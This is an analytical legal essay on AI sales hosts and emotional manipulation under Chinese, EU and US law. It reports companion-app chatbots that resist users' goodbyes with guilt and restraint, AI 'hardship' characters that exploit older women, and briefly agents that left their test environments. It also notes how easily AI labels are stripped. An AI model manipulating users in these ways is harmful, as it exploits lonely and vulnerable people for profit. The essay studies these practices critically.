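A seller who expects an identity label to reduce sales has a reason to leave it off, and doing so takes little skill. In Wondershare's livestream tool, the operator only has to clear a box. Article 9 of China's labelling measures, which Zhejiang A&F University reproduces, also lets a company supply output without a visible label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The company must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Once the seller has the file, the label depends on the seller declaring the clip as AI-generated when publishing it.

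Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to existing laws. A tool that removes watermarks from any video also has innocent uses, so its maker can deny having built it to remove labels maliciously.

Hidden marks help a platform or an investigator trace a file, but a seller can film the screen with a phone and get a new file without the original's metadata. The European Commission does not accept hidden marks as notice to the public, and it only encourages platforms to preserve them. California will place duties on hosting platforms from 1 January 2027, according to Ungovr.

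Sellers can also run a free program such as LiveTalking on their own computers, without going through a service company. The AI Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50, and in China the room operator remains responsible for the label. Enforcing either rule still depends on an inspector recognizing that an unlabelled host is AI-generated, which gets harder as the hosts improve.

Some operators leave the label off because they think the audience already knows, as Chen does with Ottilie. That argument would probably fail in the EU, where the Commission does not accept that AI is obvious when the general public, including elderly people and children, can reach the system.

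### A fully labelled host

Suppose the seller of the knee cream complies with all of these rules. An "AI-generated" badge stays on the screen, and the host opens by saying that it is an AI system working for the company that makes the cream. It repeats this every 15 minutes.

The claims about cartilage, the nine jars and the family farm are still false, and the label is no defence. In the United States, the label may even help the seller argue that nobody thought "I use it every morning" was a real customer's testimonial.

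An AI host can tell a viewer, "You told me you live alone. I'm here every night, and I'd miss you," without breaking any of the labelling duties, because she knows that a machine is speaking and who profits from the sale. In the EU, her age and the risk that she will grow attached to the host would justify more frequent reminders that it is an AI. The host might have to give one soon after saying it would miss her, but it could say the same thing again the next evening.

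A reminder that the host is an AI might make the viewer less receptive, or she might already know and still enjoy the company. But she does not know that the software picked up her remark about living alone and may be using it because lonely viewers buy more. A persuasion notice would have to tell her that, and none of these rules requires one.

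## Emotional manipulation without a false statement

The woman who lives alone can know that the host is software, know who profits from the sale, and still buy a jar of knee cream because the host offers her companionship. People who object to that sale tend to call it manipulation, but in everyday speech that word covers lies, threats, guilt trips and sometimes any effective advertisement. A legal rule would need a narrower definition.

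### Manipulation and its neighbours

A seller can change what a person buys in several ways. Persuasion, in the narrow sense philosophers use, gives the buyer reasons to weigh, such as "This cream costs half as much as the one you use." A discount also counts as persuasion because it openly changes the deal. The "persuasion rates" in the eBook experiments were broader and counted any influence that worked. Deception gives the buyer a false belief to reason from. Someone who wrongly believes that only nine jars are left may reason well and still decide badly. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative. The door-to-door salesman who will not leave the kitchen comes close to coercion, because the old man understands what is happening and signs to make him leave.

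Manipulation interferes with how a person decides. It does not remove their options or require a false belief. Scholars disagree about which kinds of interference count as manipulation.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They accept that victims may lose money but think the deeper harm is to people's control over their own choices.

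In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) calls an influence manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate, whether or not anything is hidden. He objects that such influence fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and that the choices it produces may serve the manipulator instead of the person choosing.

*Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) focuses more on firms than on messages. Sellers have long exploited weaknesses that most people share, such as a liking for prices that end in 99. Firms that study consumers closely and personalize what each one sees can also find an individual's particular weaknesses, and even trigger them, at any time and place.

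Three cases show the differences: line 6 of the knee-cream script, a tearful charity film about a real child, and a human shop assistant who is warm to everyone.

| Account | "You told me you live alone. I'm here every night, and I'd miss you." | Charity film | Shop assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Manipulative if she does not realize why the host brings up her living alone | Usually not, because the film openly asks for money | Not manipulative, unless the assistant spots a weakness and quietly works on it |
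| Sunstein | Manipulative, because it gives her nothing to reflect on about the cream | Depends on how much the film explains about the need and the use of the money | Probably not, if the assistant also talks about the cream |
| Calo | The clearest case, because the seller uses one viewer's own disclosure | Not if everyone sees the same film | Outside the account, because the assistant has no data and goes home at six |

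All three accounts cover line 6, but for different reasons, and they would disagree if the host added, "I mention it because lonely viewers buy more." The line would then hide nothing, so it would no longer fit Susser and colleagues' definition, but it would still exploit the viewer's loneliness. Some philosophers have dropped the secrecy requirement for this kind of reason. They define manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer cares whether an appeal works but not whether it gives the other person good reasons. That definition fits an AI host tuned to increase orders and watch time very well, but it also fits much ordinary advertising.

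Sunstein's definition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". A jingle does not engage anyone's powers of reflection, yet few people want to ban jingles. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of a later book, Sunstein describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from deliberating. This sounds narrower, since an openly sentimental appeal need not be a trick.

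The charity film shows that feeling and judgment are compatible. A child's need for medicine is a reason to give, and tears may help a viewer grasp it. But a viewer learns nothing about the cream from the host's supposed loneliness. Calo's concern with individual weaknesses applies less well when a seller aims one script at a whole group, as many Chinese sellers do.

A workable definition of emotional manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's feelings or weaknesses and bypasses her judgment, whether or not she notices. The exploitation element comes from Susser and colleagues, and the loss of reflection comes from Sunstein. Proving that someone's judgment was bypassed is still difficult, because a generous person and a manipulated one may click the same button.

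### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The most systematic evidence that AI products use such tactics comes from companion apps, which offer simulated friendship, romance or support. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they gain when users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user tries to leave. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of users' chats included an explicit goodbye, and longer chats were more likely to include one. A company can easily detect a goodbye and respond to it.

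The researchers audited six popular companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people sorted the replies to the farewells by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of these replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

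Some of the coding is debatable, since any friend might say "You're leaving already?" But about a quarter of the five apps' replies used only other tactics, most of them more forceful.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion named Jessie and then send one of three set goodbyes. Jessie's reply was chosen at random, and participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

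| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | None | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Hurt at being left | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
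| Something to miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chat simply continues | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies combined tactics. Every tactic in the experiment kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages elsewhere, as people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. Participants' answers afterwards indicated that they did not stay out of enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person then said outright that they wanted to go, and in 43 percent the person answered politely, sometimes reassuring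 the chatbot. Continuing to type out of politeness despite wanting to leave is a fair example of influence that bypasses judgment.

In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. In the last experiment, people read an exchange and rated every tactic more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The hurt and restraining replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others, but the "one more thing" reply did not. A company that wanted to keep users without annoying them would choose that reply, which can also be true if the chatbot goes on to say one more thing.

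Line 6 is closest to "I exist solely for you", which kept people chatting for the shortest time and was among the replies that put them off most. Line 6 may therefore work poorly on the viewer with sore knees. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the researchers suspect that guilt needs an established bond, which a host who appears every night has time to form.

The experiments measured how many minutes paid volunteers spent in a chat, not whether they bought anything. The only hint about sales is that Tannenbaum's agent did almost as well with simulated customers after it was trained not to use pressure tactics, so a competent sales agent may have little need for them.

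### Hardship stories for "aunties and mums"

Chinese reporting shows sellers attaching emotional appeals to purchase links. 齐 (2026), in *卖惨博同情、高价带货，批量“AI小海”正收割“姨姨妈妈”们*, traces the Xiaohai accounts, which Douyin acted against in October, to an earlier AI character called "Wang Jianguo", a middle-aged father in a suit. In 2025, he called older women "sister" and asked them to buy goods so that he could support his son. When platforms closed many of his accounts, operators made the son the main character.

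Xiaohai is a clean-cut student who lives with his father, has no mother and calls his viewers "aunties and mums". Classmates mock him, he falls ill, or he narrowly misses a prize. Then he takes a bottle of cooking oil from inside his jacket and asks for an order. By mid-October, videos on the topic had 600 million plays on one platform. *AI数字人“卖惨”带货 精准“收割”中老年女性* (陶, 2026), a Workers' Daily report from December, describes a winter version in which a tearful boy shows viewers his worn coat and says his father would like to buy him a new one but the family is poor. The pinned comment beneath such videos is usually a shopping recommendation.

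Other scripts are gentler. *批量“AI小海”卖惨博同情带货* (任, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster, quotes Xiaohai selling cakes of donkey-hide gelatin, a traditional tonic. He tells the aunties that he has been reading their comments for two days and that so many of them are tired and sleep badly. He says he thought for a long time before offering the cakes, because the aunties look after the whole family and never themselves. The pitch makes almost no claims about the cakes that a laboratory could test.

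The commenters were mostly in their sixties and seventies and came from more than 20 provinces. One woman ordered four items and wrote that mum would love her precious son forever. In May, a 79-year-old who lives alone and cannot read boarded a train to Yuncheng, in northern China, because Xiaohai had invited his aunties to see the apricot blossom and pick morels. A railway police officer eventually persuaded her that he did not exist, and her family brought her home.

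Buyers also paid more. A supplier told Qi that two bottles of perilla seed oil leave the factory at 34 yuan and sell through the links for 99. Other shopping sites sold the same size and brand for 60 to 70 yuan. One brand offered the account operator a commission of 52 percent of the price, and a maker of donkey-hide gelatin offered 55 percent. So a viewer who thought she was helping a poor boy paid about 50 percent more than she needed to, and most of the difference probably went to whoever ran the account.

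Estimates of total sales vary. 陶 saw products with more than a million sales in the shop windows of such accounts, including one with over six million. 齐 found that the accounts themselves had sold from a few dozen to several thousand items. The larger figures may include sales by every seller of the product, in which case the smaller ones better indicate what Xiaohai sold.

These characters find an audience quickly. 齐 made a Xiaohai video in a little over ten minutes, and within a day it had more than 4,000 plays and had brought in over 60 followers, nearly all of them apparently older women. *“霸总”围猎中老年女性，人大代表急了* (2026), a Zhejiang newspaper's report on romantic "AI boss" characters, describes a similar test in which three ten-second clips won more than 500 followers in under 18 hours. In one clip the boss was meant to take out a diamond ring but lifted only the stone, leaving the band in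 its box, and no one remarked on it. Some women sent the reporter their ages and birthdays in private messages. A line like "You told me you live alone" relies on this kind of personal detail. A matchmaking company was behind one boss, and it wanted 980 yuan for membership before it would put a caller in touch with him.

Most Xiaohai videos carried an AI label. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, told 任 that older viewers often overlook the small mark in the corner. Some take "AI-generated" to mean that the events were real but nobody could film them. Other viewers keep watching after being told the truth. One person told 齐 about a grandmother who would not listen to her family or to news reports about similar cases, and who protested when the family tried to clear the videos from her phone. Ge Yiran, a clinical psychologist, thinks some people refuse to accept the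 truth to protect themselves from shame.

The lawyers had little doubt that operators were breaking the law. Zhao sees no legal difference between a person and a digital human inventing hardship to sell goods, and thinks either can be fraud. On this view, a label tells viewers how the operator made the video but does not excuse the story. Ma Ce, a partner at the Kending law firm, told 陶 that the practice probably breaks the rules on false advertising and consumer fraud, and that fake pleas make it harder for people in real need to get help. Ma wants regulators to trace the commissions to find out who teaches the method, who runs the accounts in bulk and who profits. Li Song, a lawyer in Hebei province, told 齐 that buyers could have the purchase cancelled and claim a refund, and that an operator who set out to take people's money could face criminal charges if the sums were large enough.

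All of these arguments rest on the invented life story. Zhang Tao of the China University of Political Science and Law came closest to criticizing the emotional appeal itself, telling 陶 that sellers who rely on emotional manipulation compete unfairly with honest ones and that characters able to hold long conversations could make viewers dependent on them. If an operator cut the dead-end classroom scenes and the missing mother and kept only the concern for tired aunties, the lawyers would have much weaker arguments.

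### The argument that deception law has a gap

The case for a gap has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Deception law applies only if a seller creates a misleading impression about something material.
2. Some emotional appeals create no such impression.
3. Those appeals can still distort what people choose.
4. Deception law alone therefore cannot stop them.

A critic could attack the first premise by reading its terms broadly. The FTC's concept of materiality is broad enough to include the family farm, and a seller can also mislead by omission. The host in line 6 never explains why it mentions that the viewer lives alone. If that silence misleads her, deception law already covers the line. But sellers have never had to explain their technique. A shop does not tell customers that it trains its staff to remember their names. If a regulator treated every sales technique as a material fact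 that sellers must disclose, most salesmanship would involve an unlawful omission. The regulator could limit the duty to techniques that exploit weaknesses, but it would then be relying on the concept of manipulation to decide what sellers must disclose.

The words "I'd miss you" are a problem for the second premise. They imply a feeling, and the seller has no evidence that the software has one. On that reading, line 6 is an ordinary false claim, and a viewer who buys because she believes it has been deceived. This objection may well defeat the line as written. But it does not cover a viewer who responds without believing the host has feelings, as some participants did when they comforted a chatbot they knew to be artificial. The seller can also rewrite the line: "You told me you live alone. I'm only software, but I'm here every night if you want company." Every word of that could be true,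 and it might sell just as much cream.

The first of two familiar objections to the third premise is that advertising has always worked on feelings. Insurance companies show young families, and perfume makers rarely mention the smell. Human livestream hosts have faked divorces and even the kidnapping of their children to win sympathy, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Livestreamers’ Latest Sales Tactic*. On this view, emotion in selling cannot be wrong in itself, and its abuse predates AI. But the premise concerns exploiting a weakness. A perfume advertiser doesn't know the weaknesses of each person who sees its poster, while an AI sales agent can wait until a shopper mentions that her husband has died and then appeal to her grief.

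The other objection is that adults may choose to be moved. Ge thinks that helping a "poor child" makes some older people feel needed again. A woman might reasonably pay 35 yuan extra for that feeling, much as people knowingly overpay at a charity auction. But Xiaohai's customers, unlike auction bidders, don't know where their money goes. The objection is harder to dismiss when a viewer knows that the knee-cream host is software and likes its company.

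One test of whether a lonely shopper's choice is her own is whether she would stand by it after learning how the appeal worked. Roughly one in seven of the eBook readers who had kept the book a chatbot pushed changed their minds once they knew. By that test, persuasion overrode the considered wishes of a minority. Many of the people who kept talking to Jessie are a clearer case, because they said they wanted to leave while they were still answering. Neither result shows how many lonely shoppers would regret a purchase, but the premise requires only that some would.

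Someone who accepts all three premises can still doubt that the gap matters much. Xiaohai's operators told lies that existing law forbids, and so did the knee cream's seller in four of its six lines. If manipulative sellers nearly always lie as well, regulators can catch them for the lies. That may be true today, when an anonymous account risks little by lying, but it is less likely to stay true if enforcement improves, because the eBook chatbots rarely needed a false claim to persuade and the gelatin pitch barely contains one.

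The conclusion also applies only to deception law. In a published response to Calo, Vladeck argues that regulators could use their existing powers against some of the worst abuses of digital marketing, but is less hopeful about new limits on what sellers may say. Some of those limits might violate the First Amendment, the US Constitution's free speech guarantee. A ban on true but exploitative statements would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a ban on lies.

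## Unfair practices under United States law

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices, and a practice can be unfair without containing a lie. According to an official's speech published by the FTC (2003), the agency largely ignored the word "or" before 1964 and called whatever it objected to both unfair and deceptive. In 1964, while writing a rule on cigarettes, it adopted a separate test for unfairness. Under that test, the FTC considered whether a practice injured consumers, offended public policy, or was immoral or unethical.

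That test would suit line 6 of the knee-cream script, since many people would call it unethical to use a stranger's loneliness to sell her a jar of cream. But it also let the FTC follow its own sense of right and wrong, a freedom the official thought it had misused in the 1970s. In 1980 the commissioners narrowed the test in a letter to two senators, writing that they had never relied on the ethical question alone and would not do so in future. In 1994 Congress put a test similar to the narrowed one into Section 5(n) of the Act.

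### What the FTC has to prove

Under Section 5(n) of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for finding a practice unfair.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health. In the 1980 letter, the FTC excluded trivial and speculative harm but counted a small loss that falls on many people. It wrote that emotional impact and other subjective harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". In a footnote, it allowed for a possible exception in an extreme case where tangible injury can also be clearly shown, and compared this with harassing late-night calls from debt collectors.

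This weakens a case built on line 6 but doesn't rule it out. If the viewer's complaint is that she felt used or grew attached to software, the FTC can do little for her. But if the host manipulated her feelings and she lost money as a result, the injury is financial. Her loneliness may then explain why she could not avoid the loss.

The FTC normally expects people to compare products and avoid bad ones. It steps in when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. The letter gives the example of a company whose servicemen took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy. Another example is undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as selling fake cures to cancer patients. EU law has its own definition of undue influence. The commissioners conceded that undue influence in advertising is hard to define and said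 they would act only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury.

When it weighs benefits, the FTC also has to count the costs of its own remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

### One jar and a hundred jars

To consider line 6 on its own, suppose the cream is an ordinary rub that costs $30 a jar and does what its label promises. The host makes no false claims. One evening it tells the viewer that she lives alone and that it would miss her, and she buys a jar.

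She has lost at most $30, less whatever the cream is worth to her. The FTC could add up such losses across many viewers. If 100,000 heard a similar line and one in ten bought only because of it, those buyers spent $300,000. But the agency would have to show that those 10,000 would not have bought anyway. She could also have avoided the loss by closing the app, since she knew the price and nobody tricked her into a subscription. The seller would cite friendly conversation, which many viewers enjoy, as a benefit, while the FTC would say the seller used a disclosure of loneliness to make a sale. Even if the FTC is right about that, the case would probably fail because she suffered no substantial injury that she could not avoid.

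Now suppose she spends $3,000 over six months on a hundred jars, more than anyone needs for sore knees. The injury is substantial even for one person, and it is hard to name a benefit of pressing her to buy more cream when she already has dozens of jars.

The dispute would then depend on whether she could reasonably have stopped. The seller would point out that she had a hundred chances. The FTC's best precedent is its case against an Arthur Murray dance studio, which a federal appeals court decided in 1972 and the agency cited in the 1980 letter. Teams of salesmen put emotional pressure on customers and would not let them leave the room until they had signed a contract. The viewer can leave whenever she likes, so the FTC would have to argue that her attachment to the host kept her there as the salesmen kept customers in the room. Conversation logs could make that argument much stronger,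 especially if they showed that the host brought up her loneliness whenever her orders slowed. However, there seems to be no decided case like this one, and she might testify that the host's company was worth the money.

### Amazon Prime

So far, the FTC has acted against manipulation mainly when it is built into screens. In its *Amended Complaint* (2023), the FTC accused Amazon of using dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, to sign up customers for Prime. Prime, a delivery and video subscription, cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. During checkout, shoppers saw a large orange button with text such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", which enrolled them, and a much less visible link to decline. To cancel, they had to go through a process Amazon had named "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

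Much of the evidence came from Amazon's own files. Employees had written about "accidental" signups, and a 2019 memo listed unknowing signups as a problem. The FTC alleged that an executive told staff in June 2019 not to fix the problem unless they could keep subscription numbers up. According to another memo, the company rejected a clearer process because it would be a "shock" to business performance. While preparing for trial, the FTC found a comment that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world".

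The FTC's complaint against Amazon over Prime contained one unfairness count, for charging people without their express informed consent. The other three counts relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on charges that continue until the customer cancels. ROSCA requires sellers to disclose the terms before taking billing details, obtain informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. In September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure requirement (MLex, *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon*, 2025). He left the other disputes for trial (JURIST, *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*). Amazon planned to argue at trial that the FTC was twisting ROSCA to cover web design (MLex, 2025).

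Amazon settled the FTC's lawsuit over Prime two days after opening arguments, without admitting guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million consumers, give customers a clear button to decline Prime, and let them cancel the same way they joined. The FTC had sued under a Democratic chair and settled under a Republican one, so this kind of enforcement has support in both parties. But no court decided whether the designs were unfair.

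### From screens to conversation

The Prime case depended on customers not knowing what they had agreed to, while the knee-cream viewer knows that she is buying one jar for $30. The civil penalties in the Prime case also depended on ROSCA, because breaking that law counts as breaking an FTC rule. No comparable rule covers emotional selling, and the FTC generally cannot collect civil penalties for a first unfair practice that breaks no rule.

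Conversations are also harder to investigate than web pages. Amazon showed standard pages to millions of people, and the FTC could attach pictures of them to its complaint. A chat agent may say "I'd miss you" to one customer but not to another. Remedies are harder to write as well, because an order can require a clearer button, but a limit on how warm an agent may be is difficult to draft.

The Prime case is still useful in two ways. First, sellers who tune their agents using order data produce records like Amazon's, because estimating how many extra sales a line brings in also measures its effect on buyers. Second, a seller may violate ROSCA's requirement of a simple way to cancel if its AI agent handles cancellations and responds to goodbyes as the companion apps did. That theory would cover the cream only if the buyer had subscribed to it.

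### What the FTC has done about AI

Most of the FTC's AI cases protect people from false promises about AI. In September 2024 the agency announced five cases, three of which involved old-fashioned business opportunity schemes, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold software for making sales and service calls, over claims about earnings and refunds. In that case the agency wanted to protect the small businesses that had bought the sales agent, not the shoppers the agent would call.

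The FTC came closer to addressing emotional influence in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI's owner, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from user engagement, design characters, and check for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders for a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law, but it can use what it learns in later cases.

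In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 settlement order that had banned Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two remaining commissioners found that the original complaint had shown no injury to consumers and no evidence that anyone had published a false review. They also objected that the complaint had dismissed the tool's legitimate uses without evidence. In *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the law firm Hogan Lovells takes this to mean that the agency will want evidence of harm before it alleges unfairness. A case about line 6 would therefore need buyers with provable losses.

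On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological ends. Although the proposal is aimed at politics, some of its reasoning would also apply to sales. As quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the agency believes that companies probably deceive users if they steer a system away from the objectives users reasonably expect without adequately disclosing it. A shopping assistant that secretly favours sponsored books fits this description, but a livestream host for a knee cream does not, because viewers expect it to sell the cream.

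Comments on the statement closed on 31 July, and it still appears to be a proposal as of early December 2026. The FTC seems to have brought no case that treats an AI agent's emotional appeal as unfair. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the agency's newest AI investigation, into OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR, reportedly concerns agents that operated outside their test environments.

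### The "abusive" standard and state law

Consumer finance law has a test that fits AI agents that exploit a customer's trust better than the unfairness test does. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial company acts abusively if, among other things, it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect her own interests, or of her reasonable reliance on the company to act in her interests. The government doesn't have to prove substantial injury or weigh the benefits. An AI agent that befriended a lonely customer and then talked her into a loan might meet either condition. The standard would cover an instalment loan for a purchase, but not the purchase itself.

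New York has extended the ban on abusive practices beyond finance. Since February 2026 its attorney general has been able to act against unfair and abusive practices in any trade, under a definition of "abusive" close to the federal one. Other states have had broadly worded laws for decades. Texas law bans taking advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree". Courts in Connecticut and Illinois still use versions of the FTC's 1964 test, including its ethics criterion. An attorney general in one of these states could probably bring the $3,000 case more easily than the FTC could.

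Few state chatbot laws deal with selling. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations. A shop's sales agent probably falls within that exclusion, even if it behaves like a companion. Washington State's law, which takes effect in January 2027, bars manipulative techniques only when they are aimed at minors. These include feigning loneliness when the user wants to leave and asking the user to spend money to keep the relationship going.

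Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots deals with selling most directly. It bars the company behind such a chatbot from using what a person types to choose or tailor advertisements for other products. This rule covers only mental health chatbots, but line 6 would break a similar rule for shopping, because the host turns a remark about living alone into a sales pitch.

A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws and told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) replied that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state law, and that the FTC cannot use a policy statement to get around Congress. The order targets laws that make models alter truthful answers. A ban on exploiting loneliness would not obviously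 do that, though a seller might argue otherwise.

### Who can be liable

A business that uses an AI sales agent is responsible for what the agent does, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan quotes Ferguson comparing an AI agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do, which nobody would think of blaming. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", so a seller that keeps no logs may have trouble defending itself.

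The maker of the tool is harder to hold liable. In the Rytr order, the FTC said a supplier is liable for helping others deceive if it provides deceptive marketing material itself, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. A company that rents out a general script writer probably does none of these, while one that sells a ready-made template for fake laboratory experts probably does at least one. All three situations involve deception, so to hold the toolmaker liable for an honest line like the rewritten line 6, the FTC would have to prove that the toolmaker's own conduct met the full unfairness test.

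Platforms have separate protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a merchant's host lies on a livestream, the platform is usually not liable. The protection doesn't extend to content that the platform helped to create. Some platforms now supply the AI host and the language model that writes its replies, and a court could find that such a platform partly wrote the pitch. How Section 230 applies to generated text is unsettled, but Amazon would have a weak claim to protection for a sales pitch that its own assistant wrote.

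### Free speech

The First Amendment protects commercial speech, but less strongly than political speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision, the government may ban misleading advertising outright. To restrict truthful advertising, it must show a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without going much further than necessary.

Two Supreme Court decisions support opposite conclusions about whether states may restrict persuasive selling. In *Ohralik* (1978), the court upheld the punishment of a lawyer for soliciting a young accident victim in hospital. The state did not have to prove that she was harmed, because a trained persuader talking face to face with a vulnerable person posed enough of a risk. In *Sorrell* (2011), the court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to shape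 sales pitches. It held that a state may not restrict speech on the ground that it is too persuasive.

Line 6 resembles both cases. The seller uses personal information to tailor a pitch, as the drug companies did, and the listener is vulnerable and alone with the persuader, as the accident victim was. The viewer is in a less desperate position than someone in a hospital bed, but she is less used to sales pitches than a doctor who meets sales representatives every week. A narrow rule against using a known vulnerability in a one-to-one sales chat would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge, but a general ban on emotional selling would almost certainly fail.

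### How far the FTC should go

People who want the FTC to show restraint often cite its 1978 proposal to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board warned that the agency would become a "great national nanny", and Congress then cut back its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls. The parallel with lonely adults is fairly close, because the FTC wanted to limit lawful advertising to people it thought unable to resist it. In its comments *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), the technology policy group TechFreedom argues that the agency should leave rules on subjective harm to Congress and pursue such theories only case by case, because it has very rarely tested them in court.

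Political misuse is also a risk. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the proposed policy statement would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and would let officials pressure companies informally. An agency that could also decide which friendly remarks are manipulative could apply even more pressure. Sellers who feared an enforcement case over such remarks might make their agents curt with everyone, and some lonely customers would lose conversations they value. No experiment has yet shown that an AI host's emotional lines lead people to buy things they regret.

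Supporters of action can answer that Congress left the word "unfair" open on purpose, because sellers would soon find ways around any fixed list of bad practices. The market may not correct the problem. A woman who thinks the host is fond of her is unlikely to leave a bad review, and a competitor that refuses to use such lines may lose her business. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents gain more data, trust and access with "even less responsibility". Public evidence is also lacking partly because companies hold it. Nobody outside Amazon could have known how many signups were accidental until the FTC demanded the files.

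The arguments for restraint seem strongest against a general rule on emotional selling, which would have to define manipulation for every shop in the country. They are weaker against a single lawsuit over large losses, where the FTC would have to prove each part of the test in court and the seller's own logs would be the main evidence. The agency can also collect such records before it accuses anyone, as the companion chatbot study shows. It could ask companies that sell through AI agents the same questions, starting with whether they measure the responses of lonely customers.

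## Undue influence and manipulation under EU law

In the United States, a case over line 6 would probably fail unless the viewer had lost a lot of money. European consumer law focuses instead on how the seller affected her judgment. It bans undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to decide. The cream's low price of $30 would not excuse a seller that broke this rule.

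The ban is part of the UCPD, which also forbids misleading claims. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes the UCPD as a general safety net. The UCPD covers aggressive and misleading practices before, during and after a sale, and it applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU. A Chinese company that streams a knee-cream pitch to viewers in Lyon therefore has to comply.

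### The blacklist and the family farm

An authority that objects to a sales practice can begin with the UCPD's blacklist of practices that are unfair in every case. It has least to prove if the practice is on that list. If it is not, the authority can ask whether the practice is misleading or aggressive. Articles 8 and 9 cover aggressive practices, including undue influence. Article 5, the general clause, covers all other practices and holds traders to a standard of "professional diligence".

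Line 5 of the script, "If we don't sell out tonight, my family loses the farm," is very close to the blacklisted practice of telling consumers that the trader's livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. An authority doesn't have to show that viewers believed the story, or that pity would have influenced an average consumer. The American question of whether the farm is material to the sale of a cream is therefore irrelevant. The ban applies even if the plea is true, so a real farmer who said this about a real farm would also break it.

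I think the entry covers the line, even though the trader is the cream company and the family belongs to a presenter who doesn't exist. Viewers take the host to be speaking for whoever is selling, and a company should not escape a ban by inventing the person who begs. The seller could object that, read literally, the entry concerns only the trader's own livelihood. Even if that objection succeeded, the story would still be a misleading claim.

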